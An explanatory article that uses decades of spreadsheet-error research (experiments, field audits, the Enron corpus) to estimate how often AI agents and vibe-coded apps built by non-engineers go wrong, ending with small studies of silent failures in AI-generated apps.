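# Errors and oversight in AI agents built by non-engineers: what spreadsheet research predicts

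## What is a user-built agent, and why compare it with a spreadsheet?

A user-built agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in other software and was built by someone without engineering training for their own work. The builder writes instructions, gives the agent some data and connects it to the programs it will act in, such as a mailbox or a payment system. Companies began to accumulate large numbers of these agents in 2025 and 2026, and there is still little research on how often they go wrong. But employees have been building software without the IT department for more than forty years, mostly as spreadsheets, and researchers have studied spreadsheet errors since the 1980s. That research is the closest thing to a forecast for agents, provided agents and spreadsheets are alike in the ways that matter.

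### The terms

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its coding and work tool Codex, describes a chatbot as a system that answers questions and an agent as one that takes over a delegated task of several steps. To do this, the agent uses outside tools, inspects files, runs commands and changes documents. The distinction is blurry in practice. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT. OpenAI's accounting team built a clear example of an agent, which the company describes in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). The agent prepares parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations, and produces workpapers for a person to review.

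A no-code tool lets people build software through menus or plain language instead of code. One example is the workspace agents feature that OpenAI's accountants used. A user describes a workflow, and ChatGPT helps to define the steps, connect the other software and test the result. A sales consultant at Rippling, a workforce-software company, used the feature without an engineering team to build an agent that researches customer accounts, summarises recorded sales calls and posts briefings on deals to the team's chat. Microsoft's counterparts are Copilot Studio and the simpler Agent Builder.

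In vibe coding, a person tells an AI what software they want, runs the result and asks for changes, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined the term in a February 2025 post, which is reproduced in *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering website. Karpathy describes telling the model to halve the padding on a sidebar, accepting every change unread, and pasting error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the errors. Many professional programmers now also let models write all their code, but they review it and care about its structure. *Vibe Coding* calls this agentic programming and treats it as a separate practice.

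User-built agents and spreadsheets are both forms of end-user computing, an older term for people building software for their own work without being professional developers. The standard example is a sales manager's forecasting spreadsheet. The idea was still fairly new when the Butler Cox Foundation's *End-User Computing* (1982) applied the phrase to users who take a direct and creative part in developing and operating their systems, and who are largely responsible for their own applications and data. This means the person who builds a system also has to make sure it is right.

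### Who builds agents, and how many there are

The builders work in ordinary office functions. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer in Washington and Alaska, gave employees Copilot Studio, training and some guardrails so they could work through their own backlogs. They have built more than 900 agents. One processes contract exhibits and cut a manual job of 30 to 45 minutes to about three. At Kantar, a marketing data firm, the people who handle human resources queries are helping to build a system of about ten agents that answers them. An employment verification letter that used to take three days now takes 120 seconds, and the share of queries resolved without a person rose from zero in February 2026 to about 40% by July. Both cases come from Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). Microsoft sells the tools and chose the examples, and its figures for them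 measure speed and volume. It does not report how often the contract agent misreads an exhibit or a letter goes out with an error.

The most widely repeated adoption figure is that over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, run active AI agents. It comes from Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), a February blog post based on the company's usage records for agents that customers made in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder. Microsoft counted an agent as active if it was in production and, during the last 28 days of November 2025, a user engaged with it at least once or it ran at least once on its own. A company with 50,000 employees therefore counts if one of them used one agent once. The figure shows how many large companies have started using agents, but not how many agents each one has.

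It also doesn't establish who the builders were. A shorter summary from Microsoft attributes many of the agents to "non-technical employees", which is plausible given the tools, but the blog post contains no breakdown by occupation. The post also reports that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents, but that figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, so it is at best an indirect measure of what other employees do.

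Growth figures have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) says the number of active agents in Microsoft 365 rose fifteenfold in the year to March 2026, and eighteenfold in large enterprises. An agent again counted as active after a single day of use or a single autonomous run, and readers can't work out how many agents there are from a multiple without the starting number. Counts from single companies give a better idea of how many agents one company can have. David Johnson, who works on governance at Microsoft, puts the number on the company's internal systems at more than 100,000, and Microsoft encourages its staff to build them.

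OpenAI counts people instead of agents. According to its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), Codex had more than five million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI reports that non-developer users on organisational accounts had grown 189-fold since August 2025, from a small base, since Codex had begun a few months earlier as a command-line tool for programmers. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of OpenAI's active organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, against fewer than 1% of individual users. Most of these people were handing over tasks rather than building something that runs again next month. Somewhat closer to building is the use of "skills", saved instructions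 for complex workflows that users can share, which 26.6% of Codex users had used.

Together, these figures make it likely that large companies have many agents that non-engineers built and their colleagues rely on, and that they will soon have more. None of the figures is a direct count of such agents.

### How end-user computing spread, and who objected

People were writing their own business software before most offices had spreadsheets. For *The Management of End User Computing*, Rockart and Flannery (1981) interviewed about thirty users at a multi-billion-dollar manufacturer, which they gave the pseudonym "APEX". Employees there shared time on a central computer and worked mainly in APL, a programming language that let them get results quickly. The service had more than 3,000 users, and its use was growing by almost 25% a year, while the company's whole data-processing budget grew by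 10%. The service had grown from nothing in the early 1970s to a quarter of operational spending on data processing.

The interviewees gave several reasons for this growth, including fast development and easy access. Rockart and Flannery thought the main reason was quite possibly the unresponsiveness of the official systems department, which every user mentioned. One APL programmer described a wait of at least eight months before development began. Design and programming could then take years, the programmer said, and by that time the user's needs would probably have changed.

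The spreadsheet removed much of the remaining difficulty. VisiCalc appeared in 1979 and Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983. An analyst who had needed an account on the central machine and some APL could now type formulas into a grid on a personal computer. For *A Field Study of End User Computing*, Benson (1983) interviewed 67 end users and 19 information systems professionals in St. Louis in the winter of 1982–83. The study found that end-user computing was new but showed signs of rapid growth, and that systems departments were already trying to write policies for it.

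*User-developed software*, a note on Louise Pryor's website, quotes a 1981 paper by G. B. Davis whose title warned that systems developed by users could be hazardous to the organisation. Rockart and Flannery described a specific hazard at APEX, where one person maintained, and had never documented, a model that turned the company's budget into sales targets for each region. Regional analysts wrote their own programs to draw on it, and the results passed down to the branches and then into the systems that reported salespeople's bonuses. If any step failed, the sales force would have no targets on which to earn a bonus. APEX's documentation standards applied only to systems "critical to the business", and because users decided which systems those were, the standards were rarely applied. More mundane problems included prototypes that stayed in service for years and people retyping data that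 already existed elsewhere because they could not get at the files. *Managing the Risks Associated with End-User Computing* (Alavi and Weiss, 1985) set out risks for each stage in the life of a user's application and matched controls to them.

End-user computing spread anyway. APEX's users knew that their systems cost more to run than professionally built ones, but they paid willingly because they got the systems sooner and could change them without joining a queue. *Successful Implementation of End-User Computing*, a study of ten large firms, found that tighter control was a common response to senior managers' worries but could leave users less satisfied. By 1992, systems departments had largely accepted end-user computing. McLean and Kappelman (1992), in *The Convergence of Organizational and End-User Computing*, surveyed senior information systems executives at consumer-goods manufacturers,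 who reported that it was expanding, was merging with traditional systems and was on the whole a success. The executives were judging usefulness, however, and spreadsheet auditors later found that a tool can be very useful and still contain wrong formulas.

### The case for letting domain experts build

The main argument for non-engineer builders, that they know the task, has changed little since APEX. When a professional developer builds the system, somebody has to explain the work to the developer, and details get lost. Many of Rockart and Flannery's interviewees felt that the company's programmers did not understand their problems. *User-developed software* argues that when users build the system themselves, they remove a layer of communication between the idea and the implementation, keep control, and can hope for quick changes.

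The note also concedes that such a user is unlikely to have much software engineering experience. The choice between a developer and a domain expert is therefore partly a choice between two kinds of mistake. A developer who doesn't know that a certain supplier bills freight separately will write a well-built program with a wrong rule in it. The person who pays that supplier every month knows the rule, but may not foresee what the program will do with an invoice that has no order number. Which mistake is more common and which costs more are empirical questions that the case for domain experts does not settle by itself.

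A fair comparison also sets a user-built agent against the alternatives its builder had. For most small office tasks, nobody is offering a professionally engineered system, so the task waits in a queue or someone keeps doing it by hand and makes mistakes of their own. It is therefore unfair to object to a user-built agent only because a software team would have built a better one.

This defence is strongest for tools that only their makers use. *Vibe Coding* recommends software made this way for its author, or for a few close collaborators who understand the risks, and advises against it where use is wider or mistakes would be more serious. But useful tools tend to spread to other users. At APEX, only about 10% of users developed applications for themselves. An estimated 70% to 80% did no programming and ran applications made by others, often colleagues with titles such as "financial analyst"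 who had in effect become programmers.

Agents and spreadsheets are comparable because both spread from their maker to other people. A domain expert builds one for a task they know well, it works, other people start to use its results, and the organisation comes to depend on it without anyone having tested it as software. Builders do try their work out, and no-code tools encourage them to, but testing as software also means writing down the right results beforehand, covering the awkward cases, and rerunning the whole set after every change. The organisation may still depend on the agent or spreadsheet after its builder has left the job. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced Copilot Studio agents that have their own accounts, memory and triggers, belong to the organisation, and persist when the people around them move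 on. Agents differ from spreadsheets, most obviously because they interpret documents while spreadsheets calculate fixed formulas, but people make the two in very similar circumstances.

### An invoice agent

In an invented example, an accounts clerk handles 400 supplier invoices a month. Each arrives by e-mail, and the clerk finds its purchase order, checks that the supplier and amount match, and schedules the payment. The clerk has asked the IT department to automate the job and has been told that it might get onto the department's project list next year.

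So the clerk opens a no-code tool and describes the job in a page of ordinary English. The agent should read each invoice that arrives in the accounts mailbox, find the matching order, and schedule payment for the due date if the two agree. Otherwise it should pass the invoice to the clerk. The clerk connects the agent to the mailbox, the order records and the payment system, tries it on twenty of last month's invoices, rewords two instructions and switches it on. Within a few months the clerk has stopped opening the invoices that the agent matches, and the finance manager is using the payment schedule to plan the company's cash, although nobody but the clerk has read the instructions.

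For each percentage point of invoices that the agent handles wrongly, there are four errors a month, some of them payments to the wrong supplier or for the wrong amount. Similar agents are already in use. The consulting firm EY has one that takes small purchases from requisition through negotiation to the purchase order, and people validate the results. It had supported more than 200 transactions by July 2026, and Microsoft reports that EY expects 1,500 over the following year. OpenAI's accounting agent is even more like the clerk's. Its workpapers include control totals, which are sums that let a reviewer see whether an item was left out or entered twice. The clerk's agent produces no such totals because the clerk did not think to ask for them.

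## How often do spreadsheets contain errors?

Whether the clerk's agent mishandles 1% of invoices or 5% matters a great deal to the finance manager, but for most agents nobody knows the error rate. Researchers have measured spreadsheet errors for decades, both in experiments, where people build a spreadsheet to order, and in field audits, where experts examine spreadsheets in actual use. In the experiments, people working alone got about 4% of cells wrong. In spreadsheets in use, the share of wrong formula cells is probably nearer 1% or 2%, yet auditors have found at least one error in more than nine out of ten spreadsheets.

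### Error rates in experiments

In a typical experiment, participants build a spreadsheet from a written description of a business problem, and researchers compare the result with a known solution. Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii's business school, ran many of these experiments and also collects the results of the others. For *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003), he asked 80 business students to forecast two years of income for a company that sells microwave slow cookers. The description gave the factory rent by month, although the forecast was annual, and several prices and costs changed between the two years. All the students had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them extensively. Of the 35 who worked alone, 86% handed in a spreadsheet with at least one error.

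*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports a mean cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 experiments with 967 people working alone. The cell error rate is the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that are wrong, but some experimenters calculated the share of all cells instead, so the mean mixes slightly different measures.

Professional programmers do not do much better when they first write their code. Panko compares the spreadsheet result with four collections of industrial code inspections, about 10,000 in all. In these inspections, reviewers read finished code line by line. The lowest error rate was 1.9% of lines, from more than 6,000 inspections, and the highest was 3.7%, from 2.5 million lines at AT&T. Inspectors miss some errors, so the true rates were higher. The two groups differ mostly in how much they test afterward. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000)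 reports that software teams spend about a third of their effort on testing, which lowers the rate to between 0.1% and 0.3% of lines, while spreadsheet builders rarely test at all.

Both sets of figures fit what researchers have found about human error in general. People flip the wrong switch about once in 200 tries. When they write, calculate or program, they make one to five errors per hundred actions, and the rates are similar across unrelated fields. These rates exclude errors that people noticed and corrected. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports three experiments that counted every mistake as it happened, where the rate was 11% to 21% of cells.

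The 3.9% is an average over very different tasks. Powell and colleagues give a range from 2% to 17% for experiments with finished spreadsheets. The highest rates come from a study that looked only at cells linking one worksheet to another, which are easy to get wrong. The low end includes a task about the cost of building a wall, which Panko and Sprague made deliberately simple. Undergraduates got 2.2% of its cells wrong, but 35% of their spreadsheets contained an error.

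It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. The experimental spreadsheets were small, took about an hour to build and had no later users who might have noticed a strange total. Panko also excluded accounting and finance students from the slow-cooker experiment because they had specialised knowledge of the task, but builders like the accounts clerk have such knowledge of their own tasks. The wall task suggests that builders make fewer errors when the subject matter is easy for them, but still make many.

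### How small error rates add up

A cell error rate of 2% can make half of all small spreadsheets wrong, because a result such as a yearly profit depends on many cells. Suppose it depends on N formula cells, and each has a probability e of being wrong. Each cell is right with probability 1 − e. If errors in different cells are independent of each other, the probability that all N cells are right is (1 − e)^N, and the probability of at least one error is what remains:

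P = 1 − (1 − e)^N

With an error rate of 1% and 25 cells, P is 22%. With 1% and 100 cells it is 63%. With 2% and 35 cells it is 51%, which is also the share of wrong spreadsheets among the 1,170 from experiments that Panko tabulated in 2000, most of which had only 25 to 50 cells. (The formula goes back to Lorge and Solomon in 1955. Panko's 2003 paper misprints it with a plus sign.)

That agreement depends partly on the choice of 2%. With the 3.9% mean from the later set of experiments, the formula gives 75% for 35 cells. A fairer test compares people who did the same task but had different error rates. In the slow-cooker experiment, the cell error rate was 1.0% for students working in groups of three and 4.6% for students working alone. For a spreadsheet of 36 cells, a size chosen here to suit both sets of students, the formula gives 30% for the groups and 82% for the individuals. Thefractions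 that actually made errors were 27% and 86%, so the formula is reasonably accurate.

The independence assumption fails most clearly when people copy formulas. Someone who writes a wrong formula in the January column and drags it across to December has made one mistake that fills twelve cells. It is therefore better for N to count only unique formulas, meaning those that are not copies of another, as *Correctness is not enough* (2008) does. The paper describes a sample of professionally reviewed spreadsheets with 3,000 to 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas. If 1% of unique formulas are wrong, the probability of at least one error is 30% in a spreadsheet with 35 unique formulas and 97% in one with 350.

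Even in unique formulas, errors are not fully independent. A builder who misunderstands how the company charges for freight will probably get every freight formula wrong, and a careless builder will make more errors throughout a spreadsheet than a careful one. Errors therefore cluster in some spreadsheets and are absent from others, so the probability formula overstates how many spreadsheets contain an error. It also counts any error among the N cells, however little it changes the result.

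### Audits of spreadsheets in use

The first field audits found errors in a minority of spreadsheets. Cragg and King, who spent about two hours on each spreadsheet, found errors in a quarter of their sample. Ray Butler, who audited for the British tax authority, reported them in about a tenth of small-business tax returns, but he counted only errors that led to a demand for more tax. Later, more thorough audits found far more. Panko combines six of them, by Hicks, Coopers and Lybrand, KPMG, Lukasik, Butler again, and Lawrence and Lee. These audits took several days per spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets they covered.

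Two other audits have more detailed published methods. Clermont and colleagues, in *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008), examined three large accounting workbooks with software that highlights irregular cells. Powell, Baker and Lawson, in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), audited 50 workbooks, the most in any audit with a fully described method. In the table, a dash marks a detail that is in neither Panko's nor Powell's reviews.

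| Audit | Sample | Method and time per spreadsheet | What counted | With errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1992) | 273 tax returns | Tax audit | Errors that required more tax | 11% | – |
| Cragg and King (1993) | 20, from 10 companies | One auditor, 2 hours | – | 25% | – |
| Hicks (1995) | 1 capital-budgeting model | Team of three, several days | – | 100% | 1.2% |
| Coopers and Lybrand (1997) | 23 | Commercial audit, several days | Results off by at least 5% | 91% | – |
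| KPMG (1997) | 22 | Commercial audit, several days | "Major" errors | 91% | – |
| Lukasik (1998) | 2 | Rebuilding in a modelling language, several days | – | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% |
| Butler (2000) | 7 tax spreadsheets | Software and checks of high-risk cells, several days | Errors that required more tax | 86% | 0.4% |
| Clermont and colleagues (2002) | 3 workbooks, 78 worksheets | Software and talks with the developer | Irregularities the developer accepted as errors | 100% | 3.0% of non-empty cells |
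| Lawrence and Lee (2004) | 30 project-finance models | Commercial audit, several days | "Issues" in a first version | 100% | 6.9% of unique formulas |
| Powell and colleagues (2008) | 50 workbooks | Two programs, then reading of formulas, 3.25 hours | Errors and hard-coded numbers | 94% | 1.8% |

Much of the dispute about these figures arises because the studies counted different things, as the table shows. The two commercial audits that found 91% used a strict standard. KPMG reported a spreadsheet as wrong only if the error would have made a difference to decision makers, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and financial reporting law. Lawrence and Lee reported the questions that auditors raised when they first saw a model, which the developers then revised six times on average before it was complete. Some of those questions must have concerned real errors, but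 6.9% is not an error rate for finished spreadsheets.

Powell and colleagues made this criticism in their review, and also noted that three of the seven sources behind an earlier version of Panko's average were unpublished. Most of the seven gave little or no information about what they counted as an error or how they looked for it, and few described the spreadsheets. *Correctness is not enough* points out that the samples may also be biased, either towards spreadsheets that somebody already suspected, which would raise the measured error rate, or towards valuable ones that had already had more scrutiny than usual, which would lower it. Powell and colleagues concluded that the literature could not support a reliable numerical estimate, but they knew of no examination of actual spreadsheets that had found errors to be rare.

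The criticism affects Panko's average cell error rate more than his average share of spreadsheets with errors. Excluding the 30 models from Lawrence and Lee lowers the share with errors from 94% to 91% (50 of 55 spreadsheets). It lowers the mean cell error rate, which Panko included in the earlier version of the average, from 5.2% across 43 spreadsheets to about 1.3% across the remaining 13.

Clermont's figure is also lower if only quantitative errors, those that produce a wrong number, are counted. Of the 1,832 faulty cells, 1,222 contained a constant where there should have been a formula. Powell reports that only 241 of the faults were quantitative errors, or 0.4% of the non-empty cells. The three workbooks also had very different rates (0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%), so their average is a poor guide to the rate in a fourth.

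Butler's 0.4% figure from 2000 may instead be too low. Panko called the audit's method strong in 2016, but according to the 2000 review, it probably could not catch most of the errors because the tax authority had to balance thoroughness against cost. If so, the true rate was more than twice as high.

### The audit of 50 workbooks

Powell, Baker and Lawson tried to improve on earlier studies and published each step of their method. Their workbooks came from organizations including consulting companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and an energy firm, and some came from the web. All were complete and had been in use for some time. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was not random, so part of their criticism of other studies also applies to their own.

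The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training in the method. They ran two auditing programs on each workbook, investigated cells that broke a pattern or failed a test, and then read the remaining formulas. Each workbook took between 0.8 and 15.3 hours, including time to record the errors. The auditors could not ask the developers what a formula was supposed to do.

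Powell and colleagues found errors in 47 of the 50 workbooks, again 94%. They counted 483 errors affecting 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, or 1.79%. The largest category was hard-coding, which means typing a number into a formula instead of referring to the cell that holds it. A formula with a tax rate typed into it may be correct today but go wrong when the rate changes. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) explains that Powell's team treats hard-coding as poor practice, not as a wrong result, if the current result is right. Excluding hard-coded cells leaves 2,744 cells with errors, or 1.0% of formula cells. Powell, Baker and Lawson put the rate at 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on the definition of an error.

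This is the best available estimate for spreadsheets in use, but it averages workbooks that vary widely in quality. One workbook contained 1,711 of the faulty cells, more than a third of the total, while the median workbook with errors had 41. Some of the 47 workbooks may have had no problem worse than hard-coded numbers.

The estimate is lower than the 3.9% from experiments, possibly because users correct some errors over the years and the auditors missed others. In experiments, people who inspect a spreadsheet find about 60% of the errors on average. If Powell's auditors did no better, the true rate was between 1.7% and 3%. This adjustment is rough because the auditors had software to help them and the people in most of those experiments did not.

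### Why 94% of spreadsheets and 1% of cells are compatible

Powell's low cell error rate is compatible with Panko's high share of faulty spreadsheets, since the 50 workbooks had both a low cell error rate and a high share of faulty spreadsheets. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, so a 1% error rate would mean about 13 wrong cells. By the compounding formula, even 280 independent formulas with a 1% error rate have a 94% chance of containing at least one error.

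But most of the 1,294 formulas were copies. The median number of unique formulas was 105 by one program's count and 193 by the other's. If 1% of these were wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 65% or 86%, which is below what the auditors found, so the error rate per unique formula must have been higher than 1%. The median faulty workbook had seven separate errors, and dividing this by the number of unique formulas gives a rate of roughly 4% to 7%, counting hard-coding as an error.

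That figure is a crude calculation from medians, but it is probably the better one to compare with research on human error, because people make mistakes when they write formulas, and copying only spreads them. In Powell's audit, the average error covered ten cells. So a builder who writes a hundred different formulas should expect several to be wrong, whether the finished spreadsheet has a thousand cells or fifty thousand.

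A spreadsheet can count toward the 94% without giving its users a seriously wrong answer, because some errors sit in cells that feed no important result and others change it by a trivial amount. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a serious error. Consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko in 2003 that about 5% had serious errors, which is hard to reconcile with KPMG's 91%.

### The Enron spreadsheets

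After the energy company Enron collapsed, its e-mails and their attachments became public during the legal investigation. This let researchers study spreadsheets that nobody had picked out for an audit. Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, extracted 15,770 readable workbooks, of which 9,120 contained formulas. The workbooks with formulas had an average of 2,223 each, 100 of them unique, so they were at least similar in scale to those in Powell's audit.

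In 2,205 (24%) of the workbooks with formulas, at least one cell displayed an Excel error value such as #DIV/0!, which appears when a formula divides by zero. Not all of these are mistakes, since a division by zero may only mean that somebody has not yet filled in an input. An invalid reference, which Excel shows as #REF!, is more likely to be a mistake, and 931 workbooks (about 10%) had one.

The 24% figure covers only errors that Excel itself reports. It leaves out silent failures, which are wrong results that look normal and raise no error message, and these are the errors that the experiments and audits measure. No program can find them all in the Enron files, because whether a formula is wrong depends on what its author meant it to do. The 24% is therefore not evidence for or against the 94%.

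Schmitz and Jannach (2016), in *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, worked out what some formulas were intended to calculate. They looked for successive versions of the same workbook in which somebody had changed only a few formulas, and read the accompanying e-mails. In one case the sender wrote that a colleague had pointed out an error, and the new version multiplied 1,500 by the value in cell D10, where the old version had used D4. From about 200 files with matching names and a few dozen e-mail conversations, they identified 28 formulas that had certainly or almost certainly produced wrong numbers. Their collection gives some idea of the kinds of mistake people make at work, though it was not designed to estimate an error rate.

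### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

Panko and Halverson divided the errors that produce wrong numbers into three types. A logic error is a wrong rule or formula. A mechanical error is a slip, such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. An omission error leaves out something the task needed. In the slow-cooker forecast, taxing revenue instead of profit would be a logic error, pointing to the first year's sales instead of the second year's would be a mechanical error, and forgetting the owner's salary would be an omission error.

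In one experiment by Panko and Halverson, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% mechanical errors and 31% omissions. In Panko and Sprague's wall experiment, 44% were logic errors, 3% mechanical errors and 53% omissions. Panko attributes the many omissions in the wall experiment to the wording of the task, which said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. Participants had to keep all three numbers in mind, and many forgot one. The share of logic errors was nearly the same in both experiments, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

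Errors found in real spreadsheets have a different distribution. Half of the 28 errors that Schmitz and Jannach found were mechanical, nine were logic errors and five were omissions. But somebody at Enron had already noticed and fixed these errors, and a reference to the wrong cell is easier to notice than a flaw in the reasoning. Powell and colleagues used different categories and classed 33% of the separate errors as wrong references, 22% as wrong logic and 3% as omissions.

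The gap between 3% and the 31% or 53% in the experiments probably reflects differences in method more than differences between builders. An experimenter wrote the task and knows what a complete answer contains, but Powell's auditors had only the workbook, where a cost the developer forgot leaves no cell to inspect. Field audits therefore probably undercount omissions and, as a result, total errors. In Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment, one of the first on spreadsheets, 63% of the spreadsheets had errors, but only 44% did when omissions were excluded.

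The same difficulty affects the other two types. In an experiment, a researcher can watch somebody type a wrong cell reference, but an auditor who finds it a year later often cannot tell whether it was a slip or a misunderstanding. The share of errors that field audits assign to each type should therefore carry less weight than the total number of errors.

### How much experience helps

In Brown and Gould's experiment, nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers each built three spreadsheets, and every developer made at least one error. Panko and Sprague gave the wall task to three groups to compare levels of experience. Undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, compared with 2.1% for business school students with little or no experience building spreadsheets at work and 1.1% for those with at least 250 hours of experience.

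Panko reported in 2000 that the groups did not differ significantly. But the experienced group had only 17 members, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Halving the error rate would be a useful improvement, and it is about what one would expect from studies of other work. Panko cites estimates by Swain and Guttman (1983), who compared people with less than six months' practice at a task with people who had more. The two groups made errors equally often on step-by-step tasks under ordinary conditions. Novices made twice as many errors on tasks that call for diagnosis and decisions, and on both kinds of task under moderately high stress. That was the highest ratio, and practice beyond about six months hardly lowered the error rate.

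Working conditions can matter more than experience. In the same estimates, a practised worker under moderately high stress makes five times as many errors as usual in a task that requires decisions. Very low stress doubles the usual rate, presumably because people stop paying attention.

These findings are partly reassuring for organisations that let non-engineers build software. A new builder is likely to make at most about twice as many errors per formula as a practised one, and will catch up fairly soon. But organisations cannot expect experience to bring the rate close to zero. The ratio also applies only to single actions, such as writing a formula, and does not measure how well a beginner plans the software as a whole, for example whether they allow for an invoice that arrives without an order number.

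### Evidence since 2020

The 94% figure still circulates, sometimes as news. In August 2024 the science news site Phys.org ran the headline *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*. The study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), reviews earlier literature and is not a new audit. "Critical" is also too strong for much of what the older auditors counted. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of publicly reported failures, gives cell error rates of one to five percent, based on papers by Panko and by Powell's team from 2008.

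The standard figures are therefore nearly two decades old or older. They are probably not badly out of date, though only a new audit could confirm that. People make errors at similar rates in quite different kinds of work, so the figures do not seem to depend on a particular version of Excel.

*Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) is an experimental study of how correct formulas become wrong when someone later rearranges the spreadsheet, a source of error that older experiments mostly left out. If a cell in Google Sheets adds up rows 2 to 7 and a user inserts a new row directly below row 7, the total does not include the new row. Sorting a table can also cause errors, because a formula may still refer to the same cells after the sort has moved other people's data into them.

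Twelve people, mostly students or recent graduates, worked in Google Sheets on tasks adapted from real spreadsheets, such as a teacher's gradebook and a payroll table. They wrote formulas and then had to insert, sort or move rows. The tasks included seven opportunities for this kind of error. In six of them, 30% to 83% of the participants who could have run into the problem left a wrong formula in the spreadsheet. The error was most common when participants added a column of project scores to the gradebook, and ten of the twelve did not notice that the existing average excluded it. The seventh opportunity, copying a formula down a column, caused no errors.

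These percentages are not comparable with Panko's 3.9% because they measure the share of people who made a particular error, not the share of cells that were wrong. Coblenz and colleagues also chose the tasks because they were likely to break formulas, and twelve participants are too few for precise rates. But the experiment shows that a builder can get every formula right and still end up with a wrong spreadsheet after an ordinary edit. An auditor who finds a total that stops one row short usually cannot tell whether its author made the mistake or a colleague added the row afterwards.

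## What has been measured so far in agents and apps built by non-engineers?

Nobody appears to have published a field audit of user-built agents like the spreadsheet audits. Such an audit would show how often agents in actual use make errors. As of December 2026, the nearest evidence comes from small apps that researchers built by vibe coding, security checks of apps on the public web, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers.

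These sources report different kinds of error. A functional error gives a legitimate user a wrong result, such as a payment for the wrong amount. A security error lets someone see or do something they should not. The accounts clerk's agent could pay every invoice correctly and still let anyone in the company read the suppliers' bank details. Most of the large samples cover only security, because researchers can check whether an app has a login without knowing what results it should give.

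The rates also have different units. A per-app rate is the share of apps with at least one error, like the 94% figure for spreadsheets. A per-run rate is the share of tasks the software gets wrong, which is what the clerk's finance manager needs to know. A bug that affects only foreign-currency invoices makes an app count as faulty, but it might spoil only one invoice in two hundred.

### Functional errors in vibe-coded apps

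The most detailed functional test is small. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) built the same four apps with three AI systems: Claude Opus 4.7, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3, and Lovable, a commercial vibe-coding product. They gave all three systems the same prompts and took each app through four rounds: a first version, a new feature, a reorganisation of the code and a change to an existing feature. They wrote down beforehand what each app should do, and checked by hand whether it did.

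The study found 23 distinct silent failures in five categories, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system.

| Category | Example | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| The display does not match the data behind it | A promotional code failed when the shopping cart held limited-edition items | DeepSeek |
| A later change removes an earlier rule | A task could go straight from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier prompt had forbidden | All three |
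| A visible feature does nothing | Users could drop a card on the archive area, but the card was not archived | Claude, DeepSeek |
| A change breaks something that worked | Cards stopped showing their status after the task board became a whiteboard | All three |
| The app does not save data properly | A conference organiser's speaker list and schedule vanished when the page reloaded | Lovable |

The image gallery had two failures with all three systems. Clicking a small picture opened a different one, which a user would notice at once. The second failure was harder to spot because it appeared only after a reload. When a user marked a picture as a favourite, the app stored the picture's position in the gallery instead of its identity, so the saved favourites later pointed to different pictures. Sorting a spreadsheet can break its formulas in a similar way.

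In the speaker scheduler, an early prompt limited each speaker to one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot. The two rules are compatible, but all three systems dropped the first when they added the second. A builder who tried the new feature would see two speakers in one slot, as requested, and would have little reason to retest the old rule.

Vir and colleagues did not report how many features worked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 23 failures. They also wrote the prompts themselves, so the study leaves out any mistakes office workers would make in describing what they want. Eleven of the 23 failures involved a missing or wrong link between a user's action and its intended result.

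Failures of this kind have persisted through at least one generation of models. In November 2025 DAPLab, the Columbia University lab where Vir and colleagues work, finished building more than 15 apps with five coding tools, two of which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lab grouped hundreds of failures into nine patterns, including misapplied business rules, badly managed data and failed connections to outside services. In one example, a shop gives 10% off orders over $40, but the AI takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. A customer who buys a $50 item and a $30 item therefore gets $5 off instead of $8. In another, a journal app could not reach the service meant to summarise an entry, so it displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day.

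DAPLab gives no rates either, so the two studies cannot show whether the newer Claude model made fewer such mistakes. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with models released since.

### A teacher's school-trip app

Despite these problems, a non-programmer can already get a useful app by vibe coding. Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no software development experience, wanted an app for managing school trips. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how she wrote a detailed specification in Romanian, with rules such as a class size of 10 to 27 pupils and a limit of one class per pupil per year. Google AI Studio, which builds apps from written prompts, produced the app in about seven minutes.

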